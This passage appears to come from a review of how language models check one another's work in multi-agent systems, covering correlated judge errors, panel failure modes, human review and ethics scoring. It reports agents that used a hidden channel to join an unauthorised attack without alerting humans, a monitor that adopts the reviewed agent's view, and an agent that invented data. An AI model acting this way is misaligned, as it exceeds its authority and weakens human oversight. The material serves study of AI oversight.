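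These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but evidence from 2026 is similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though with 15 models, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

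*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an exception when it scored models on the fidelity of their responses to 62 tasks. Eight of the models did badly on much the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Claude and Gemini, which scored best, was only 0.12. With 62 tasks, the true correlation between them could plausibly be as high as 0.36, and the study didn't test the models as checkers. Still, it suggests that two strong models from different developers can have quite different weaknesses, so it is worth measuring how much a particular pair's weaknesses overlap.

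### How many independent votes a panel contains

The earlier calculation for a panel of verifiers assumed independent errors. When errors are correlated, a panel of *k* judges is worth fewer independent ones. If each pair has the same correlation ρ, the effective number is:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those items may have had wrong reference labels, in which case judges that answered correctly would have been counted as sharing an error.

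*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap. Its ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family shared noticeably more errors than judges from different families, but the panel was still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

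The same problem can occur when many organisations each run their own check. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to screen the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some employers would have drawn the same model by chance, which accounts for part of the overlap.

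### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors make a judge too generous to models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own. After accounting for the accuracy of the models being judged, the relationship was weaker but still significant, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

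In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If each model was as accurate in free text as on multiple choice, the judge must have accepted at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's.

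Kim and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism, which need not involve any preference for a familiar style. A judge that relies on its own answer accepts wrong answers that match it and rejects right answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. It therefore overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones. When the checker is weaker than the worker, some of the answers it rejects will be right answers that it could not have produced.

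Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. They also measured similarity using multiple-choice questions, which may miss other things models have in common, such as how they write or plan.

### Whether a checker from another developer does better

*When Does a Second Model Help?* compared reviewers running on GPT-5.4 with fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6. Both reviewed 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Their scores did not differ significantly, but they found partly different errors. The fresh Claude sessions did better on code, while the GPT-5.4 reviewers did better on documents.

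The combination did better than two reviews by the same Claude model:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% |
| One by Claude Opus 4.6, one by GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

Replacing one of the two Claude reviews with one by GPT-5.4 therefore cut the share of errors that both reviewers missed from 57.3% to 43.3%, or by about a quarter. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than Claude's. These results fit the earlier finding that a reviewer from another model family can raise accuracy, but they don't show that any outside reviewer will.

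The experiment's main weakness is that it used planted errors rather than the worker's own mistakes. Claude had no particular reason to be blind to planted errors, so the test may understate the advantage of a different model. The records of the Claude reviews also lack the model's raw output, and the author excluded one set of 30 because most of its findings appeared in the script that wrote the files.

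*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested verifiers on wrong answers that six models had given to questions about medical images. Each verifier judged all the wrong answers in a fresh context, without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for each verifier's general leniency and how convincing each model's mistakes were, the researchers found that verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. This is the most direct evidence against the premise, because the verifiers did worse on the errors they would have to catch when checking their own work.

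Studies can also define "another model" loosely. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) treats a base model and a further-trained version of it as different families. A Llama model checking its base model's work would therefore count as cross-family verification, although much of its knowledge comes from the initial training they share.

### A manager on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a manager and a worker that ran on the same model in a real business. In the first phase, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and employees persuaded Claudius to sell goods at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, to which Claudius reported through a Slack channel. The manager set sales targets, told Claudius that every financial decision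 needed its approval, and banned prices that gave a profit margin below 50%.

After the manager arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. The manager refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the shop gave up all the revenue from the sale. These are relative changes, so they don't show whether the shop gave away less in total. Some of the approved requests may have been reasonable.

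The two agents also failed together in other ways. An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager called the idea "brilliant" and drafted the terms. Neither agent noticed that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. The manager cancelled the deal only after another employee pointed this out. On some nights, the agents exchanged increasingly grand messages until morning, including several about "eternal transcendence".

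The shop's finances improved a lot during the second phase, and weeks with a loss became rare. But many things changed besides the manager:

- Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5.
- It gained a customer database, better web search, and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item.
- Anthropic improved its instructions.
- Employees grew tired of pressing it for deals.

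Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started making money despite the manager. One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of any new product a customer requested before making an offer. Prices were higher and waits longer as a result, but both were more realistic. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, also worked better than the manager. Anthropic credits this partly to the clear division of duties, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

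Anthropic says the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and notes that both ran on the same model. The project is a realistic example of the problem, but it doesn't establish that the shared model was the cause, because Anthropic didn't try a manager that ran on another developer's model. Anthropic also suspects many of the agents' mistakes came from training them to be helpful. Other developers train their models to be helpful too, so a different model might have been just as lenient.

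### Whether agents restrained one another

Agents in a collective without an appointed checker might still object when others do something wrong. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. They were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to exchange messages. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the participants ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

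Many of the 1,200 agents weren't active when the attack took place, so the overall numbers make joining look less common than it was. Of the 533 that were active, more than 90% joined. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent reasoned that the task was impossible and that its "peers" were already taking part, so it should continue.

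METR found only a few cases of restraint. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's systems, but kept using access that it shouldn't have had. A third proposed emailing a dataset's owner and asked the other agents to approve or veto it. One vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that proposed it complied. METR searched only a sample of transcripts for some kinds of behaviour, so there may have been other cases.

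A search of all the transcripts (about 1,300) found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of the agents did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead.

The agents failed to hold back more than they failed to see the problem. When nearly all the agents run on the same model, they may make the same choice even if each can see what is wrong with it. But the incident doesn't test a designed checking layer, since none of these agents had the job of checking the others and no governor imposed formal sanctions. According to a researcher METR cites, the agents had also been trained to collaborate in some situations. That training may have made them more willing to join.

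The investigation had a related problem. The transcripts were too long for METR's staff to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attacking agents also ran on. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. Another analysis agent that METR had review the case suggested that the summary might have made the action sound *too* concerning, because other agents on the board had approved the action.

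### When the same model can still catch the fault

A checker can still be useful when it runs on the same model as the worker. Part of the problem comes from where the work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to assess the risk or correctness of actions in four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models missed more bad actions when the action appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new context. Telling a model that the action was its own did not by itself make it more lenient. Checking the work in a fresh session should therefore help, even without hiding who did it.

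This is consistent with *Verification Mirage*, where models favoured their own wrong answers even in a fresh context. A new session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks or change which wrong answers seem plausible to it. The benefit also varies. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Claude's score for finding planted errors rose only from 27.1% to 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session, a difference that was not significant. That weakens the same author's earlier argument for reviewing work in a new session, though these reviewers also no longer saw the original request.

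In that study, 52% of the errors found by either of two fresh Claude sessions were found by both. For pairs of different models, the share was 37% to 46%. A second review by the same model can therefore add something, but probably less than a review by an equally capable model of another kind.

Giving a checker different information can help more, as it does for critics that use outside evidence. Claudius's fixed procedure made the same model look up facts it had previously guessed. The manager had no comparable instruction to check whether an unusual contract was legal. It accepted the legal objection as soon as someone raised it, so a legal search before signing might have been enough to catch the problem.

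A different task can also change what a model notices. The agent that vetoed the email in the July incident had been asked directly to consent or veto. METR thinks it likely that this agent took part in the attack, yet it objected when its task was to judge one proposed action. A single case can't show how often such a request would work, but it suggests that a model asked to review an action may apply a standard it ignores as a participant.

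Planted faults are a poor test of these benefits, as the earlier sabotage experiments suggested. Khullar and colleagues warn that a monitor can look more reliable on fixed examples than it will be when it judges its own actions. A test of this premise should use mistakes the workers actually made and present them to the checker in the same form as in the finished system.

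## How the checking layer itself breaks down

A verifier can time out, return a reply that the surrounding program can't read, or contradict another verifier, and the system needs a rule for what to do then. These failures violate the fourth premise of the argument for checking, which is that the checking layer does not break.

### Failing open and failing closed

If the booking desk fails open, letting flight changes through unchecked when the verifier times out, customers notice no interruption, but anyone who can cause an outage can get a forbidden change through. If the desk fails closed, an outage blocks legitimate changes too, and an attacker can shut down the desk by overloading the verifier.

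Whether a system should block or allow an action when its checker fails depends partly on whether a wrong action would do more harm than a delay. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks developers' messages to coding agents for sensitive data. The filter blocks a message if its classifier takes more than 10 seconds, if the service fails, or if the reply is unreadable or contains an unknown verdict. The reasoning is that nobody can undo a data leak, while a wrong block only inconveniences a developer.

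Whether a verifier should fail open or closed also depends on how much of the work is faulty. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check agents' work. On one coding task, a verifier written by the model Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 cases correctly and timed out on the other six, of which five were faulty and one was sound. Failing open, which accepts work when the verifier times out, would have passed the five faulty cases. Failing closed, which rejects it, would have wrongly rejected only the sound one. In a system where nearly all work is sound, most timeouts would occur on sound work, which failing closed would reject.

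Some systems have a default that their developers may not have intended. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent programs call a language model and act on its reply. In STORM, a research tool, a model judges whether a user's topic is appropriate. The model is told to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but the program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". A lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer therefore counts as approval, even though the same code rejects the topic if an error occurs.

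Weng and colleagues found checks both before and after the model call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% met all of the study's requirements. This standard is strict because each place had more than five requirements on average and failed if it missed any of them. A language model drew up the requirements from a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, and human reviewers corrected them.

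A checker can also disappear without causing an error. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of the damage that agents do, reports that a misspelled server name in its test software would have silently dropped a verifier, which could have turned a failed run into a pass. None of the 76 verifiers had this fault, and the researchers added a safeguard against it.

### Missing verdicts on a panel

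When several verifiers vote, the effect of a missing verdict depends on both the default and the voting rule. Suppose one of three verifiers returns nothing:

| Voting rule | Missing verdict counts as | Approvals needed from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | Rejection | Approval is impossible |
| All three must approve | Approval | Two |
| Two of three must approve | Rejection | Two |
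| Two of three must approve | Approval | One |

The first row is the most cautious, but a single unreadable verdict is enough to block work. If each of three verifiers independently fails to return a readable verdict 10% of the time, the panel will block 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of all work regardless of its quality. The last row lets a single verifier approve work that another has rejected.

A system also needs a default for when a worker and its verifier disagree. In the airline and retail experiment, if the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the third went through anyway. The system could instead stop the task, ask a different verifier or call a human.

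### A panel that could not approve

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) shows how cautious rules can combine to disable a panel. The system it describes searches for a proof about error-correcting codes. Two parties exchange bits so that one can learn the other's message, while an adversary erases some of the bits. Mathematicians know that a code can survive when 3/5 of the bits are erased and that none can survive when 2/3 are, but not the exact limit.

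Software called a proof assistant can check proofs in a formal language. This system writes informal proofs, so it relies on other language models to check them:

1. A prover agent writes an attempt. It can create sub-agents and consult a library of earlier results.
2. A coordinator decides whether the attempt claims to be a complete proof, without judging whether it is correct.
3. If it does, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review it, and all three have to approve.
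4. An extractor copies lemmas, smaller results that may help with later proofs, into the library. It takes them from both attempts and reviews.

Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, each time with a different model as the prover. The runs took 186 hours in total and cost $5,694. Of 37 attempts, 12 were presented as complete, and the panel approved none of them.

In ten of those 12 cases, approval was impossible because it had to be unanimous and the Claude verifier gave no verdict. It returned no readable output eight times and an API error twice. The system failed closed, recording each missing verdict as "not approved", just as it would a real rejection. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the researchers.

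GPT-5.4 rejected all 12 attempts, so the fault didn't change any of the results. But the panel would probably have rejected a correct proof too, and the overall result would have looked the same. Xu and colleagues recommend recording abstentions separately from rejections, and reporting an error whenever a panel's result includes an abstention.

Another safeguard in the same system failed without warning. The prover was supposed to create sub-agents no more than five levels deep. The limit worked with GPT-5.4 as the prover, but Claude reached level 8 and Gemini level 108.

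### Judging proofs without a known answer

In three of the 12 cases, the Gemini verifier approved a proof that GPT-5.4 rejected. Each proof was meant to show that the limit is 2/3, and Gemini described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". Gemini was probably wrong, since Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem, but no expert checked the three proofs.

A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models was an important protection. Only two of the 12 proofs came from a prover other than Gemini, so Gemini must have approved at least one of its own proofs, and weaknesses shared by the prover and verifier may have contributed. However, the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a second review by the same model, which might also have found the faults.

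These cases also show the danger of failing open, which means counting a missing verdict as an approval. The Claude verifier worked in only two of the 12 cases, so in at least one of the three disputes, Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave the only verdicts. If the system had failed open and required only two approvals, it would have announced a solution despite GPT-5.4's objection.

### When critiques enter memory

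The panel rejected everything, so every substantive review in the study was a critique of a failed proof. The extractor still took 24 of the 93 lemmas it added to the library (26%) from these reviews. One of these lemmas is that balancing *p* with ½ − ⅛*p* gives *p* = 4/9, "not 5/8".

The arithmetic is correct, but the reviewer was using it to show that the proof's own equation didn't give the result the proof claimed. The extractor kept the calculation and dropped the argument it was meant to refute, so in the library the statement looks like an established fact about the problem. A correct critique can therefore still put a misleading statement into memory.

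The extractor resisted bad proofs, as Xu and colleagues had designed it to. It took an average of 0.25 lemmas from proof attempts with arguments invented on instruction, compared with 3.82 from genuine attempts. But nobody had considered that the reviews could also mislead it.

Later provers did encounter these lemmas. Of the library's 1,469 answers to provers, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a review. Almost all of these went to GPT-5.4, making up 18% of the answers it received. None of GPT-5.4's own attempts had reached the panel, so these lemmas came from reviews in the other runs, which shared the library.

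The study doesn't show that the lemmas misled anyone. To test that, the researchers would have to withhold them and compare the resulting proofs. The other 69 lemmas came from unverified attempts, so they weren't necessarily more reliable. Xu and colleagues suggest labelling each lemma from a review with the argument it helped to refute, or not extracting lemmas from reviews.

False information in shared storage can do harm, as it did in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it, although humans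 repeatedly told them that there was no list. A misleading lemma could persist in the same way, although the false information in this case didn't come from a critic.

### The regress argument

If workers need checkers because language models make mistakes, then a checker that runs on a language model needs its own checker, and so on. The workers' messages can also influence a checker that reads them, so it may go wrong just when the workers do. By this argument, adding agents can never make a collective trustworthy, because there is always a last checker that nobody checks.

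This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee from a stack of fallible checkers, but a verifier can be worth having even if nothing catches the errors it misses. Designers still have to decide where to stop adding checkers. They can stop at a deterministic check, at a human reviewer, or once they have measured an error rate they are willing to accept.

### Ending the regress with deterministic checks

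A deterministic check, such as a programmed rule, always gives the same verdict on the same input. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to translate an airline's written policy into ten rules, which ordinary software applies to every tool call. In 250 simulated conversations, agents succeeded 47.6% of the time with these rules and 47.2% with a prompted verifier. They succeeded in all five attempts at a task 32% of the time with the rules and 38% with the verifier. Neither difference was significant. The verifier needed 347 model calls and took 74% longer, while the rules took about three microseconds per decision.

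A language model wrote the rules, so they can still be wrong. But a person can review ten rules once, before the system starts, instead of reviewing hundreds of verdicts while it runs.

Programs written by models do contain mistakes. On one retail task in *VerifierBench*, a verifier written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all nine sound cases because it was written to handle structured data but received a plain user ID. Verifiers written by two other models judged all 17 cases correctly. Such a mistake is easier to find than a prompted model's occasional misjudgement, because running the verifier on a single sound case would have exposed it.

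Deterministic checks also need a default for cases their rules don't settle. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that compares the options in an agent's command with a list of valid ones. In one example, a simple version would block a valid command, while a version that abstains in unclear cases would let it through. The design assumes that agents make mistakes but don't try to game the check.

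*VReAct* (2026) reports that with deterministic guards, every run ended for a recorded reason. That makes failures easier to trace but doesn't mean the answers are right. The pilot study produced no confidently wrong answers, so it couldn't test whether the design would catch them.

### Ending the regress with human review

People can judge cases that no fixed rule covers, but they are slow, so many systems send them only the cases where model uncertainty is high. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) tested such a system on 112 chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm, of which 68 were safe and 44 unsafe. One agent labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or uncertain. A triage agent sent uncertain cases to a risk agent or a legal agent, and a human received any that remained unresolved.

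All the agents ran on GPT-5. In two versions, each agent gave several answers and the majority decided. These are averages over five runs, compared with a single agent that referred its uncertain cases straight to a human:

| | Single agent | One answer per agent | Three answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to a human | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
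| Unsafe replies labelled safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe replies labelled unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 |

The workflow greatly reduced the number of cases sent to humans, but its gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the accuracy figures seem to count every case sent to a human as a failure. If the human always chose the right label, the single-agent system would be right about 87% of the time and the workflow 88% to 89%. The study doesn't report how accurate the human reviewers were.

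Escalation also can't catch mistakes the models make confidently. With one answer per agent, about 12 wrong labels per run never reached a human, and the human saw only one case across all five runs. The number of unsafe replies labelled safe rose slightly, though this could easily be due to chance.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. The paid testers of Claude Code rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex and may lose the skills they need to judge them. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and adding known faults to the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent or undo its actions.

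Human checkers make mistakes too, but the regress of checkers can end with a human because an organisation can hold a person responsible for a decision, which it can't do with an agent.

### Ending the regress at a measured error rate

Another way to stop is to add checkers until the next one costs more than it saves. Take the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, with verifiers that independently catch 80% of unsafe actions and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If each verifier checks what the previous ones let through:

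| Verifier | Unsafe actions it stops | Safe actions it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 495 |
| Second | 16 | 470 |
| Third | 3 | 447 |

The third verifier blocks about 140 safe actions for each unsafe one it stops. That may be acceptable for large bank transfers but probably not for flight changes. If the verifiers tend to miss the same faults, the second and third catch even fewer additional ones.

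This approach requires knowing the error rates. If a checker catches all 300 faults in a test, its true miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided that real faults resemble those in the test. Someone has to decide the right answers for the test cases, but they can spend far longer on each one than a live check allows. The error rates must also be measured again when the agents or their tasks change.

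A test of the checking layer should include correct work as well as faulty work and run through the whole system. If Xu and colleagues had submitted a few proofs they knew were correct, the rejections would probably have led them to the missing Claude verdicts. Testing each verifier's judgment separately might not have revealed that one missing verdict blocked the entire panel.

### Checks between organisations

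In the systems discussed so far, one organisation could choose all the checks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, considers agents that deal with other organisations' agents. If the organisations agree on common rules, each can still check only its own agents, so any wider checks have to come from the agreement or from shared infrastructure. On the open internet, nobody can impose common checks, and the framework advises organisations to treat unknown agents as potentially hostile.

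The framework doesn't prescribe particular controls. It lists options for each problem and identifies who could apply them:

| Problem | Some of the checks it suggests | Evidence or example it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Agents interpret the same data differently | Shared definitions, standard message formats, joint tests | A hypothetical order for 18 bags of coffee that the supplier reads as 18 crates |
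| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Monitored channels, labels showing where data came from | 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Quotas, prices, automatic pauses | Simulations in which language models usually depleted the resource |
| Pricing agents collude | Monitoring of prices across all sellers | Simulations, and a rise of about 36% in margins at German petrol stations with one or two competitors that adopted pricing algorithms |
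| An agent makes an unauthorised deal | Confirmation of terms, a cooling-off period | A hypothetical purchase above the buyer's limit |

In the last example, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The check fails open without any crash because its result is out of date. Checking the limit again just before the agent commits would prevent the mistake, and a cooling-off period would give the company time to cancel.

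The framework suggests investigating failures with a shared log in which each organisation signs the records of its own agents. The log would reveal later tampering, and the signatures would show who vouched for each record, but neither would prove that the recorded action took place.

Most of the evidence concerns the problems, and little of it measures how well these checks work between organisations. The petrol stations didn't use language models. Reid and colleagues also cite research showing that monitoring, quotas and graduated penalties can protect resources that people share, but agents may not respond to penalties as people do. They acknowledge that data on real failures are scarce, partly because organisations worry about their reputations. They also found in discussions with industry that organisations rarely build systems of deliberately connected agents, even internally, so there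 has been little chance to test checks between organisations.

Shared checks also need someone with the authority to act on their results. A marketplace could fail closed by pausing all trading when its agents behave abnormally. On the open internet, a failure can spread across many platforms, and no single operator can stop it. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wider shutdown.

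## Whether checking makes a collective more ethical

The fifth premise of the argument for checking is that the checker applies the right standard. A checking layer that catches every violation and never breaks can still do harm if its standard is wrong.

### Compliance, harm, cooperation and ethics

Claims that a checking layer makes agents more ethical often rest on a narrower measure, such as how often agents follow rules or cooperate. In each of these cases, an agent achieves one aim and fails at another:

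| Aim | What it requires | Case where it comes apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Obeying the written rules | The booking agent refuses to move a basic economy customer to an earlier, half-empty flight, and she misses her father's funeral |
| Avoiding harm | Leaving nobody worse off | The booking agent falsely tells a customer that only one seat is left, and she books the flight she was going to book anyway |
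| Cooperation | Acting for the agents' joint benefit | Two airlines' agents keep fares high together, and passengers pay for it |
| Ethical conduct | Doing what is right, all things considered | The refunds agent tells a customer that the booking agent overcharged her, although its instructions forbid discussing other agents' mistakes |

An experiment can measure the first three aims once someone has defined the rules, harms and payoffs. For example, the rule checks at the airline desk measured compliance, and CoopEval measured cooperation. Measuring ethical conduct also requires taking a side in moral disputes. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences may see nothing wrong with the lie about the last seat, while someone who thinks people have a right not to be deceived will object.

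### How Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance works

An experiment by de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, tried to score the ethics of cooperation directly. They simulated 80 agents in a network where a few agents, called hubs, have many more connections than the rest. Every 10 steps, a language model (Llama-3.3-70B) receives a summary of the population and proposes a persuasion campaign to make the agents cooperate more. The system adds variants of this campaign and some deliberately manipulative ones, for a total of six candidates. It then picks one in one of three ways:

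- **Ungoverned.** It runs the campaign with the highest expected gain in cooperation.
- **Filter only.** It rejects any campaign that uses fear, makes exaggerated or misleading claims, or has an intensity above 0.80. It then runs the most intense one left.
- **Governed.** It applies the same filter, then makes a weighted choice that balances expected cooperation against manipulation and pressure on the agents. It also cuts the campaign's dose by 30% and makes its effect fade faster.

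The 80 agents are not language models. Each has a disposition to cooperate, a susceptibility to influence and an accumulated exposure to campaigns, and cooperates at random with this probability:

chance of cooperating = σ(−0.25 + 2.1 × disposition + 0.85 × exposure × susceptibility)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An agent with the average starting disposition of 0.42 and no exposure cooperates about 65% of the time, and any exposure raises that rate.

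### The Ethical Cooperation Score

To penalise cooperation that comes from manipulation, de Curtò and de Zarzà multiply four measures, each between 0 and 1:

Ethical Cooperation Score = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

Integrity is meant to capture whether campaigns corrupt what agents believe, and fairness whether hubs and other agents get similar exposure. These are the averages over the last 15 of 100 steps in one run:

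| Condition | Cooperation | Autonomy | Integrity | Fairness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governed | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.741 |
| Filter only | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.733 |
| Ungoverned | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.959 | 0.888 | 0.645 |

The ungoverned population cooperated most but scored lowest. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that cooperation needs governance to be ethical and that a filter alone is not enough.

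The results don't support the claim that governance outperformed the filter. The governed score was only 0.008 higher than the filter's, while each score had a standard deviation of over 0.04 from step to step. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave a better test. The averages were 0.737 and 0.726, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). However, every governed run scored higher than every ungoverned one.

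The comparison with the filter also doesn't isolate the effect of the weighted choice, because only the governed condition had the smaller dose and faster fading. If exposure is roughly proportional to dose divided by the rate of fading, those two changes alone would cut exposure by about 53%, while the weighted choice picked campaigns that were only 11% less intense.

The filter's ethical rules made no difference either. In the main governed run, the filter rejected 23 of 60 candidate campaigns, and all 23 were over the intensity limit. Some also used fear or misleading claims, but the limit alone would have rejected them.

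### What the score can and can't show

Most of the governed condition's advantage over the ungoverned one comes from autonomy, which de Curtò and de Zarzà define as:

autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × average of (exposure × susceptibility)

The formula for autonomy gives lower values as exposure rises, and the governor is designed to reduce exposure. With an average susceptibility of 0.55 and average exposures of 0.135, 0.370 and 1.235 in the three conditions, the formula gives autonomy of about 0.99, 0.96 and 0.88, close to the reported values. The experiment confirms that the governor reduced exposure, but it provides no separate evidence that agents were freer to make up their own minds.

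The ranking also depends on the figure 0.18, which the paper doesn't justify. Without autonomy, the scores would be 0.764 for the filter, 0.752 for the governed condition and 0.743 for the ungoverned one. With 0.10 in place of 0.18, the filter alone would still come out slightly ahead. De Curtò and de Zarzà didn't vary this figure when they tested how robust the score was to changes in four other settings.

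A condition with no campaigns would have been useful. With no exposure, autonomy is 1. If integrity and fairness were also 1 and dispositions didn't change, the score would equal the starting cooperation rate of about 0.65. By this measure, leaving people alone would be no more ethical than running fear campaigns on them, which conflicts with the view that manipulation is wrong in itself.

The simulation illustrates that a system that maximises cooperation will use manipulative methods if they are available and nothing counts against them. It provides no evidence of ethical judgement by an agent, because the agents follow an equation, and no evidence that language models choose to manipulate. Llama consistently proposed campaigns with moral themes and factual claims. The fear campaigns were among the candidates that the system was designed to add, and the ungoverned program selected one every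 time because it predicted that they would produce the most cooperation.

### Whether group discussion changes moral judgements

Language models give moral judgements when asked, and discussion can change those judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement. Each agent then reflected privately and rated how acceptable the proposed action was, from 1 to 7.

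In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, groups of agents rated the harm as more acceptable than single agents did, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. The shift appeared in all six models, though for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that diverts a danger towards one person.

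Groups of people shift in the same direction, and earlier research suggests this is because they become more sensitive to consequences. The cause in language models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups of models became more impartial, meaning more equally concerned for everyone. But their table of results by model lists lower impartiality in groups for five of the six models, and greater acceptance of direct harm for five of the six. Unless the signs in the table are reversed, willingness to harm explains the shift better than impartiality does. It would also help to test a single model that reconsiders its answer six times, since the shift may come more from extra deliberation than from interaction with other models.

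Whether the shift is a moral error depends on the ethical standard used, and philosophers are divided on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Either way, a hospital that approved a model because it refused to sacrifice patients couldn't assume that a team of copies would refuse too.

The order in which agents speak can also change the verdict, although it is morally irrelevant. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, choosing those that had divided human commenters most. The models answered at the same time in some debates and took turns in others.

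When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 66% of the disputes. Over the full debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict only 3% of the time, and Claude 28%. When they answered in turn, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict it had already given, but it usually seemed to defer to another model's verdict when it saw that first.

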